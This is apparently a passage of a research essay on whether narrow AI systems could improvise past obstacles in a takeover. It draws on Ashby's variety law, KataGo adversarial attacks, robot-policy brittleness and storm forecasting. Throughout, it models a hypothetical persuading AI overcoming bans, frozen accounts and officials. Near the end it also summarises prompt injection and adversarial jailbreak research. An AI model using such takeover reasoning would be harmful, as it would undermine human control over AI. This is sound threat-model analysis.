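He described regulation as a game against the world. A disturbance occurs first, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. In the invented table below, the persuader's operation meets one of four disturbances. Outcome *a* means the plan continues, and *b*, *c* and *d* are different setbacks.

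| Disturbance | Use spare servers | Use a second account | Hire a lobbyist | Recruit a new helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | a | b | c | d |
| Frozen bank account | b | a | d | c |
| Ban on contacting officials | c | d | a | b |
| Helper resigns | d | c | b | a |

A persuader with all four responses can always get *a*. With only the spare servers and the second account, it can still get *a* after a power cut or a frozen account, but a ban or a resignation leads to a setback whatever it does.

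Ashby proved a general limit for tables like this one, in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. To get the same outcome in each new row, it has to move to a column it hasn't used yet. After *c* rows it has used every column, and the next row must bring a new outcome. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

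V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. In base 2, four disturbances have a variety of 2 and two responses have a variety of 1, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 1, meaning at least two different outcomes. This is the *law of requisite variety*. Ashby stressed that it does not depend on experiment. It concerns how one can fill in a rectangular table, so no new invention could overturn it.

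The law supports part of the premise. A system with few responses can't hold its course against many different disturbances if each one needs its own response. The system must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. Ashby set his readers an exercise about a general facing ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can send him a total of 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of what he would need to counter every move. Ashby also applied the law to dictators, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to only one man-power, although people called it total. An AI system could exceed one man-power by running many copies of itself, but copies of a persuader mostly add more persuasion, which doesn't help with disturbances that need something else.

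However, the law doesn't require the responses to come from general intelligence. It requires only that the right response exists and that something selects it at the right time. One of Ashby's illustrations is a camera, which isn't intelligent but needs at least twenty settings to photograph twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance. A regulator can also get its responses from elsewhere. If voltage fluctuations threaten someone's equipment hundreds of times a second, he can't react to each one, but he can pick a stabiliser from a catalogue.

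People often quote a stronger version, in which a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that this is false in general, because the surroundings or the system's own structure may absorb some of the disturbances. This absorption, called buffering, adds another term:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

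The larger K is, the fewer responses the regulator needs. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell turns many different blows into the same negligible knock, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to parry each thrust. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment with only two actions, moving randomly at a higher or a lower rate. A narrow system with large reserves of money and hardware would be more like the tortoise than the fencer. It wouldn't have to understand why a data centre had failed if it could lose several and keep running.

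### Levels of generalisation

Buffers and stored responses won't cover every unforeseen obstacle, so it matters how far a system can go beyond what it has learned. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a scale for this. The lowest level consists of programs that face no novelty, such as one that has worked through every position in noughts and crosses. Systems at the next level, local generalisation or robustness, can handle new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier recognises a cat in a new photograph. Systems with broad generalisation, or flexibility, can handle a whole category of tasks and settings without further human help, including situations their creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples were a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Systems with extreme generalisation can also handle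 entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Flexibility includes getting past unforeseen obstacles, and a system can have it within a single broad activity such as driving. If flexibility is a separate level, a system can improvise without being a general agent, which counts against the premise. Chollet thought that even the most advanced systems of 2019 arguably hadn't reached this level, so he was describing a possibility. A defender of the premise could reply that no system will ever be flexible at driving without also being fairly general, which is roughly what Aguirre suspects about the last stretch of reliability in driverless cars. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the meanings of "flexible" and "general".

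Chollet warned that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A system that gets past an obstacle may have improvised, or it may have practised on something very similar. An observer can't tell which without knowing what the system was trained on.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even humans do not have general intelligence. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and we hardly notice what we do badly. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are bad at it, and ordinary computers beat him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead for adaptability, by which they mean how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

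Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answer seems right about obstacles, because improvisation has to produce something suitable in time, and being able to learn electrical engineering eventually doesn't help during a power cut.

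If humans can improvise without being generally intelligent in the strict sense, then improvising can't require general intelligence in that sense. The premise has to mean something weaker, perhaps that improvising requires roughly a human's breadth of ability. Even this is vague. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to combine them into a single score. Humans fail almost completely in the deep sea or in interstellar space. But a takeover would happen among human institutions, where human breadth is especially useful, so the premise is more plausible for obstacles such as banks, parliaments and police than for obstacles in general.

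### A definition that settles too much

Narrowness can also be defined by who does the adapting. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) calls a system narrow if a human outside it has to produce the new behaviour when a change in circumstances requires it. Narrowness in this sense does not depend on how capable the system is. Most large language models count as narrow, because people adapt them by rewriting prompts or retraining them. Narrowness also comes in degrees, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions is narrower than one that needs ten.

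This makes the third premise, that narrow systems fail outside their training domain, nearly true by definition. If only people can supply the new behaviour and nobody does, the system carries on as before and fails wherever its old behaviour no longer works. Kriuk calls brittleness a structural consequence of locating the means of adaptation outside the system. The premise is not entirely true by definition, because some new circumstances don't call for new behaviour and a slightly narrow system may make most of the changes itself.

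That would make the premise useless in practice. To predict whether a particular persuader would fail after the power cut, someone would first have to know whether it was narrow in Kriuk's sense, which depends on whether it could adapt to things like power cuts. It makes more sense to define narrowness by breadth of competence and then find out how well narrow systems adapt.

Kriuk's book also contains an argument against the second premise. He distinguishes adaptivity from generality. His example is a program that chooses its own method and settings for each problem in a certain class of equations but can't do anything else. The example doesn't apply directly to takeovers, because he is mostly concerned with how people configure learning systems, not with how an agent behaves in the middle of a task. But it does show that a system can adapt without human help and remain narrow in the ordinary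 sense.

### Chess under old and new rules

A chess engine can handle new positions because the rules and the goal stay the same, so it can look ahead and pick a good move.

Suppose the organisers of a chess tournament announce that a player who gets stalemated now loses instead of drawing. The human players read the announcement, but the engine keeps playing expertly by the old rules until a programmer changes them. It then searches correctly under the new rules straight away, although its evaluation of positions will be slightly off because the old rules shaped it. So the engine has most of what it needs to adapt, but it can't detect the rule change on its own.

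Programs that learn chess by imitation and don't search ahead are a less clear-cut case. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a neural network of this kind. The network followed the rules even in positions very unlike its training data, and it often played sensible moves in unfamiliar puzzles and variants. It was weaker at changing its strategy. It adapted only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which one side has a large crowd of pawns and no king, and it played clearly worse than programs that search.

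But against human players on the website Lichess, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess. Part of the reason may be that the humans were also less prepared, since they could no longer use memorised openings. An unforeseen obstacle often disrupts everyone involved, so a system that adapts badly can still win if its opponents adapt no better.

### Adaptation by trial and selection

Bacteria that evolve drug resistance are probably the clearest counterexample to the claim that improvisation requires general ability. Suppose an infection contains ten billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million carries a mutation that protects it from a new drug. The drug kills all but about a hundred. If the survivors double every half hour, there are ten billion again after about thirteen hours, nearly all of them resistant. Nothing in the bacteria's past had prepared them for the drug, and no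 bacterium understood anything, but the population still produced suitable new behaviour in time to survive, which meets the definition of improvisation.

Ashby thought natural selection explained how regulators first arose. He argued that a regulator is either a survivor of selection or the product of another regulator. He also showed how much the speed of selection depends on the kind of test available. By his figures, finding one particular atom in the visible universe means picking one from about 10^73. Checking a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number wouldn't fit across his page. Asking which half of the universe the atom was in, then which half of that half, and so on at one question a second, would take just over four minutes.

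Tests that rule out half the possibilities at once are rare, but many problems can be split into parts that can be solved separately, which helps almost as much. A machine with 50 dials, each with 25 settings, has about 10^70 combinations, far too many to try. If it is possible to tell when each dial is set correctly, regardless of the others, 1,250 trials are enough.

A narrow system could get past some very strange obstacles by trying things, as long as it can make many attempts, learn something from each one and survive the failures. The bacterial population could lose 99.999999 per cent of its members and still recover. A takeover attempt could rarely survive failure on that scale. The persuader can try a thousand versions of a letter on members of the public, but it may get only one conversation with the head of the army, and an offended general is likely to warn others. A few of the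 bacteria also differed from the rest, an advantage that copies of a single system lack.

Turing hoped that deliberate search would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would improve it. A system that could do this for itself would need far fewer attempts. But finding out why a plan failed often requires knowledge of whatever domain it failed in, so the premise that improvisation requires general intelligence regains much of its plausibility when trials take a lot of time or resources.

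### An agent that had never seen the whole puzzle

If real trials use too many resources, a system might simulate them instead. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) tested whether a small, narrow agent could solve a new kind of problem this way. The agent lives in a simple grid world. Zombies chase it, and it loses points when they touch it. "Angels" wander around and kill any zombie they touch, which earns the agent points. A "killer block" is a tool that can be used once, either to kill a creature or to break down a door.

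During training, the agent encountered zombies, angels and killer blocks individually and in pairs, but never all three together. It was then given a test that combined them. The agent starts in the open among zombies, with one killer block within reach. Nearby are two closed rooms, one holding a cow as a distraction and the other holding angels. Using the block on a zombie leaves the agent unarmed against the rest. The best plan is to break down the door to the angels' room and let them deal with the zombies.

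Before its one real attempt, the agent plays through the situation three times in imagination, for 30 steps each time, and remembers what happened. To encourage it to use its imagination, the researchers kept adding training tasks on which its score improved most between the first attempt and the last.

The agent rarely opened the angels' door in its first imagined attempt at the test, but by the real attempt it had usually settled on opening it. When the imagined attempts took place in an exact copy of the game, it opened the door in 86 per cent of runs. To check that the imagined attempts were guiding the agent, the researchers changed what it experienced in them. It opened the door in 61 per cent of runs when it gained no points for an imagined angel killing an imagined zombie, and in 25 per cent when it lost points for this.

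The agent improvised even though it can do nothing outside a tiny grid, so improvisation doesn't always require broad competence. The result is modest, though, because it comes from a single test task and the agent scored well below the maximum of 8 points. The agent also did worse when it had to imagine the game with its own learned model instead of the exact copy of the game. Further tests traced most of the loss to the part of the model that predicts what will happen next. So the agent could make good use of imagined attempts, but it was less good at imagining them accurately. The persuader would have the same trouble on a larger scale. It could rehearse a conversation with a minister quite realistically, but most of what it imagined about repairing the electricity supply would be wrong.

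### How wide a domain is

The agent had never seen its test problem, but it had learned every piece of it and how any two pieces affected each other. The chess engine had no information about the new stalemate rule. This difference seems to matter more than how strange a situation looks. A new situation is inside a system's domain if it combines familiar elements under familiar rules, and outside it if it includes an element or rule the system has never learned. A narrow system can improvise inside its domain, sometimes very well. Outside it, the system has to rely on buffers, low-stakes trials or help, unless it can learn the new element quickly, and a system that can do that for most elements is no longer very narrow.

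A narrow system's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how much of the world its domain covers. Suppose a takeover involves twenty obstacles, and the system has a 95 per cent chance of getting past each one inside its domain and a 50 per cent chance for each one outside it. Its chance of getting past all twenty is about one in ten if two fall outside the domain, and about one in 1,700 if ten do.

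Chess is a very small domain, but the size of persuasion as a domain is much harder to measure. A program that tests different headlines and keeps the ones people click on is persuasive in a way, though it knows nothing about its readers except what they click, and no one expects it to take over a government. To win over a finance minister, a system would have to follow what the minister said about bond markets, party rivals and the next election, and give answers an expert would take seriously. Flattery and threats require less knowledge, but the system would still have to know what the minister is proud or afraid of. People talk about everything, so a system that learned persuasion from a vast range of human conversation would also learn a good deal about banks, laws and probably power cuts. It may therefore be quite hard to build the system in the opening example, which is superb at persuading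 ministers but can't make sense of a statute.

Software security is wide in another way, because banks, hospitals and power stations all run on software with the same kinds of programming error. A system that breaks into computers can therefore attack many institutions without leaving its domain. The domain also suits trial and selection, since feedback is quick and clear (a break-in either works or doesn't) and the system can practise unobserved on its own copy of a program. But moving a bank's money without causing a panic, or bargaining with a government over a power grid that the system has shut down, involves economic and political obstacles, and practice at finding programming errors won't help much with those.

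## Superhuman game players against opponents who change tactics

The best Go programs play far better than humans, under rules that never change, but they have still lost repeatedly to opponents who are bad at Go. This complicates the argument so far, which is that a narrow system is fairly reliable inside its training domain and struggles outside it.

### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers set out to beat it.

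Wu explains how KataGo works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and produces some plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search procedure plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and repeats the process. The network and the search together play better than the network alone, so KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself, and the network is trained to predict the moves that the combination chose. This improves the network, which in turn makes the combination stronger.

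Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that makes a particular opponent play badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained two of them against KataGo. Each attacker began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. An untrained attacker would never beat the full program, so they started each one against an old, weak version and moved it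 on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo would pass while some of the attacker's stones still stood in its territory, so that territory didn't count under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against the network without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

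They trained a second attacker against this patched version, with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 36 of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones. The ring encloses some of the attacker's stones, and others close in from outside. Once the ring has no empty points next to it, the attacker captures the whole group. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

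According to Wu, the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it encloses two separate holes, called eyes. A quick way to judge whether an eye is real is to look at the points around it, but this can give the wrong answer when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary ones. Wu says humans can make the same mistake at first but usually understand the idea quickly once someone explains it.

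Amateurs easily beat the attacker, so it did not win by being better at Go. It also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program and its search still predicted the moves KataGo would have made.

Humans were much better at using the trick against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several more top programs.

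### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence more thoroughly, along with two others. By then KataGo had trained on the hand-made positions for more than twice as long. For the second defence, the researchers staged a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that this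 was why KataGo misjudged large rings. The researchers instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained a new program that reached the level of top humans.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
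| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Another ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Of the successful attacks, only the "gift" was new. In it, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing one back. The others were all variations on the ring. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of example games from the same project, describes how the attacker with the 81 per cent win rate begins by getting KataGo to form "bamboo joints", pairs of stones two spaces apart. These are usually efficient because they connect securely, but here they become parts of a ring.

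The defences did make attacks harder. The same attacker won only 4 per cent of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. But training the attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation that went into the program it attacked.

Tseng and colleagues identify two gaps. First, defences don't generalise efficiently. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but a ring of a different size, or with a different group of stones inside it, could still beat it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to deal with. Second, the arms race produced too few kinds of attack to train on, partly because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Learning to resist an attack that never changed took little computation.

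### Whether the weakness has closed

Later work has reduced the problem. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. It played 720 games against the original ring attacker, all starting from positions where a ring had already begun to form. It lost about 24 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent for a purely convolutional network. But the team did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and new attackers broke every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried.

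KataGo has since gained transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says they will misread complicated fights less often. Rings may still work against them, since the earlier transformer program lost to rings too. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of ring positions correctly because of the added examples. He still considers the problem unsolved, because the details can combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all.

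In July 2026 a human beat KataGo without any such trick. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match with a two-stone head start in each game, and lost the first one badly. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he then gave up his riskier approach and settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won the second game by four and a half points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by eleven and a half, again by avoiding fights and securing territory.

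Shin found a better plan after one loss, while KataGo's network changes only through further training. But he started with a lead worth about 17 points, and KataGo had just 20 seconds per move. The match is encouraging for people resisting a takeover only if they too start well ahead.

### Tries, access and a frozen target

The researchers who beat KataGo could lose as many games as they liked. People resisting a takeover might not have that advantage, because a government that misjudges its first attempt to stop the persuader may not get a second. If each attempt to find a weakness had one chance in 200 of succeeding, the chance of finding it would be about 99 per cent over a thousand attempts but less than 3 per cent over five.

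Wang and colleagues also had a copy of the system to practise on. This advantage is easier to imagine in a real emergency, because the company that built the persuader would probably still have its weights, which Wang and colleagues did not let themselves use. Computing time need not be an obstacle either, since their second attacker took about 2,200 days of training on a single graphics chip, or a little over two days on a thousand. Practising would be harder, because a simulated cabinet meeting is only a guess at how ministers would behave, whereas a simulated game of Go is exactly like a real one and has a clear winner.

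People can sometimes beat a program without having a copy of it, as Pelrine did against programs whose networks played no part in the attacker's training. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, is an older example. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions and then won more than 99 per cent of its matches against the public. But a few teams found a repeatable way to beat it, with no access to the program except by playing against it.

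KataGo also stayed the same while the attackers learned. A smaller result in Wang and colleagues' paper makes it fairly clear how much this helped them. An attack that worked on an early version of KataGo did not work well on later versions, so defenders who practised on an old copy of a system that was still learning might prepare for weaknesses it no longer had. The system's learning would also stop defenders from using one trick for long. By the end of the nine-round arms race, KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but it was still vulnerable to new ones, and it had needed a great many games against attackers to get that far. The persuader couldn't learn from its defeats in this way, because it couldn't risk losing many governments.

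*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports an experiment in which attackers and a defender both revised their programs over eight generations, in one simulation of a driverless car and another of a walking robot. In the driving simulation, new attacks beat old defences, the defender recovered some of its losses, and the attackers then began to target the new defence. Some failures persisted throughout. The researchers ran each simulation only once, so chance may have affected the order of events, but the results suggest that a specialised system that keeps adapting can recover some of its losses without becoming safe.

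Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weaknesses until they did about three years later. Strong opponents who simply tried to play well did not find the ring attack. This counts in the narrow system's favour, because a takeover that lasted only months could be over before anyone found the equivalent.

### Failures inside the domain

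KataGo failed within its training domain, whereas under the third premise narrow systems should fail when they are taken outside it. A ring consists of ordinary stones that both players placed legally, under the rules KataGo trained on, and KataGo was trying to win in the usual way. This weakness is more serious than the one in the objection, because staying within their speciality doesn't protect narrow systems from an opponent looking for gaps.

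Even if rings were outside the domain because the training games contained so few of them, nobody could have said where the domain ended until the attacker found the edge. Someone planning to use a narrow system for a takeover would have the same difficulty knowing its limits in advance.

In the earlier arithmetic, a system with only two of twenty obstacles outside its domain had about one chance in ten of getting past all twenty. If its opponents turn one of the other eighteen into something like a ring attack, which it survives 3 per cent of the time instead of 95, its chance falls to about one in 320.

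It is less clear that KataGo failed because it was narrow. Knowing about law or electricity would not have helped it protect its stones. It could not learn a simple idea from one or two examples, as amateur players do. Broad systems may be better at this, but that would need to be demonstrated.

### Whether general models are exempt

General models have the same kind of weakness. An attacker needs only one route that a defence has missed, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes years of researchers designing defences against one attack and others getting around them with a different one.

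Language models can learn to resist attacks by training against an attacker, much as KataGo did. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested a model trained this way on prompts meant to make it produce harmful answers. The model resisted them better than models with other defences did. But attacks that adjusted to the model generally succeeded more often than a fixed list of prompts, partly because one of these attacks had full access to the model's weights.

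Prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, is a weakness more relevant to a takeover. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a test that keeps rewording such instructions until they get past whatever defence an agent has. In the paper's words, the attacker "always moves last", because if developers train a detector on the reworded versions, the attacker can run the same process against the new detector.

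An AI agent attempting a takeover would have to read a lot of text written by other people, and its opponents could plant instructions in it. The strongest defences in the *AutoDojo* tests restrict where an agent may get the details of its actions, such as the recipient of a payment, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. An agent could protect itself in the same way, but it might then lose the flexibility that was supposed to give general agents their advantage, such as the ability to act on a stranger's unexpected offer of help.

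## Specialised systems when ordinary conditions change

The researchers who beat KataGo searched for positions it handled badly. Storms and power cuts occur regardless of a system's weaknesses, so a specialised system might cope with them much better. They are therefore an easier test of the third premise, that narrow systems fail when events take them outside their training domain.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. For a driverless car trained on recordings of dry Californian streets, light rain is a small shift and a Norwegian snowstorm is a large one, even though nobody is trying to make the car crash. *Brittleness* is a sharp fall in performance after a small or ordinary change in conditions. The car may drive a little worse in light rain and still arrive, but if it leaves the road, it is brittle, as we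 would expect if the premise were true. The evidence is especially detailed for robot arms and weather forecasting, where specialised AI does very well under normal conditions.

### Robot arms and memorised movements

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs the arm's next few movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The policy retains some broad knowledge, but it can only move an arm, so it counts as narrow here.

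Researchers often compare these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The usual test has four groups of ten tasks, with 50 human training demonstrations for each task, and many policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects in almost exactly the same places, so a policy could do well by repeating a memorised movement.

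Zhou and colleagues tested policies by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Rewording the instruction made little difference. When objects swapped places, the scores of two policies, OpenVLA and π0, fell from over 90 per cent to zero, but a newer one, π0.5, scored 38 per cent on one group of tasks. All three scored close to zero when the task changed.

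Some of the failures look very much like memorisation. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed on nothing. When a can of alphabet soup was there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". The policy largely ignored its instructions, which explains why rewording them did so little harm.

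A robot policy's failure to combine two learned tasks matters more for the argument about improvisation. The policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. The small agent in the zombie game, by contrast, coped with a new combination of familiar elements. So a narrow system may be unable to improvise even with familiar pieces, and whether it can seems to depend on how it learned them.

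The scores for changed tasks may be too low, however. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) explain in *RageVLA* that the benchmark writes the new instruction inside a task file, but the usual software takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. A policy may therefore receive the old instruction and lose marks for following it. The public leaderboard gives π0.5 a success rate of 1 per cent on changed tasks, but it reached 26 per cent when somebody re-ran it with the new instructions. The second figure comes from an online discussion thread and Singh and Kanjilal did not check it, but the explanation is plausible. The problem does not affect the results for moved objects, because the instruction in those tests is still correct.

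### Which changes do the most damage

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies against seven kinds of change. The table gives percentage success rates for three of them.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | 94 | 95 |
| Camera position | 60 | 16 | 4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37 | 7 | 50 |
| Wording of the instruction | 82 | 61 | 72 |
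| Lighting | 86 | 80 | 59 |
| Background | 92 | 79 | 80 |
| Image noise | 77 | 79 | 25 |
| Layout of objects | 77 | 70 | 34 |

Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose, both very ordinary changes, lowered success rates the most overall. A person reaching for a bottle hardly notices where their hand started, but a different starting pose eliminated nearly all of π0's successes. Changes to object layout lowered success rates much less than in LIBERO-PRO, partly because this category includes tests that only add extra objects to the scene. Several policies handled the extra objects quite well but did much worse when the target itself moved.

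Moving the main camera disrupted OpenVLA-OFT less than most other models because it also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. The success rate of a version without the wrist camera fell to 17 per cent. The extra camera reduces the effect of the disturbance, much as the tortoise's shell does in Ashby's example.

These results fall between the two outcomes the premise has to distinguish. OpenVLA-OFT kept working under most changes, though somewhat less well, but was brittle under one or two. Its success rate averaged about 73 per cent over the seven kinds of change. If a job involved one change of each kind in turn, and the outcomes were independent, it would get past all seven only about 8 per cent of the time.

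Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, collected data that can test the assumption of independence. They ran each policy on 400 starting set-ups under six different changes, first separately and then all at once, at three levels of severity. For five of the six policies, the share of set-ups that survived all six separate tests was higher than the product of the six success rates. For OpenVLA-OFT under mild changes, the difference was 4.6 percentage points. Some set-ups are easier than others, so failures tend to fall on the same set-ups. This correlation made Nate Silver's calculation too pessimistic, and it slightly helps the narrow system.

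Applying all the changes at once produced failures that the separate tests had not revealed. Under mild changes, a policy called VLA-JEPA failed in 13 per cent of set-ups, and in three quarters of those it had handled every change individually. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.5 per cent of set-ups after passing all the separate tests, but succeeded in another 13.75 per cent after failing at least one of them. The overall success rate therefore barely moved, although more than a quarter of the individual results changed. Similarly, testing the persuader separately against a power cut and a ban on contacting officials would not show what it would do if both happened together.

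Newer policies cope better with changes in what the robot sees. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded 97 per cent of the time on ordinary LIBERO and 80 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training. The policy in *JevVLA* (2026) also reached 80 per cent. Its success rate was still lowest for changes to the arm's starting pose, at 66 per cent, and to the camera, at 76 per cent.

Moved objects and new tasks remain harder. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) describes a policy trained on ordinary LIBERO that scored 93 per cent on reworded instructions but 18 per cent when objects were moved and 21 per cent when the task changed. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), the arm's typical failure after a change of task was to do the old one.

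### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The robot policies differ in design, size and training data, so comparing them can't show exactly what made one of them brittle. Weather researchers ran a more controlled experiment by deleting part of the training data.

The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Running it repeatedly gives a forecast for several days. Like most AI weather models, it is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, and has no equations of physics built in. Models of this type now beat the best conventional forecasts on many measures. The researchers were worried about the rarest and most destructive weather, because the training data may contain no examples of it.

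In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. To create one artificially, they took weather data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the scale of 1 to 5. They trained the weather model FourCastNet from scratch on the remaining data, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

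The model could not forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. Its predicted pressures fell towards the lowest values in its tropical training data and then nearly levelled off, barely going below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast in the set showed the storm weakening at first and never approaching its actual strength.

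Deleting the storms had shrunk the training data by a quarter, which might have caused the poor forecasts. So Sun and colleagues trained another version on an equally small set that kept the strong storms, and it forecast them fairly well. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, so bad luck in a single run is not a good explanation either.

The model trained without strong storms was as good as the others at predicting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. Neither its ordinary performance nor its forecasts revealed the problem, and it predicted a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming. KataGo's estimate that it was winning, one move before it lost a ring of stones, was similarly misleading. This is bad for a system that relies on getting help with whatever it can't do, because it first has to detect that something is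 wrong.

Some knowledge carried over from one ocean to another. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions of the model, one without strong storms in the western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. On Category 5 storms in the ocean whose strong storms were left out, each version did much better than the model trained without any strong storms. Both predicted that the storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, though they were usually less accurate than the model trained on all the data. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the full model.

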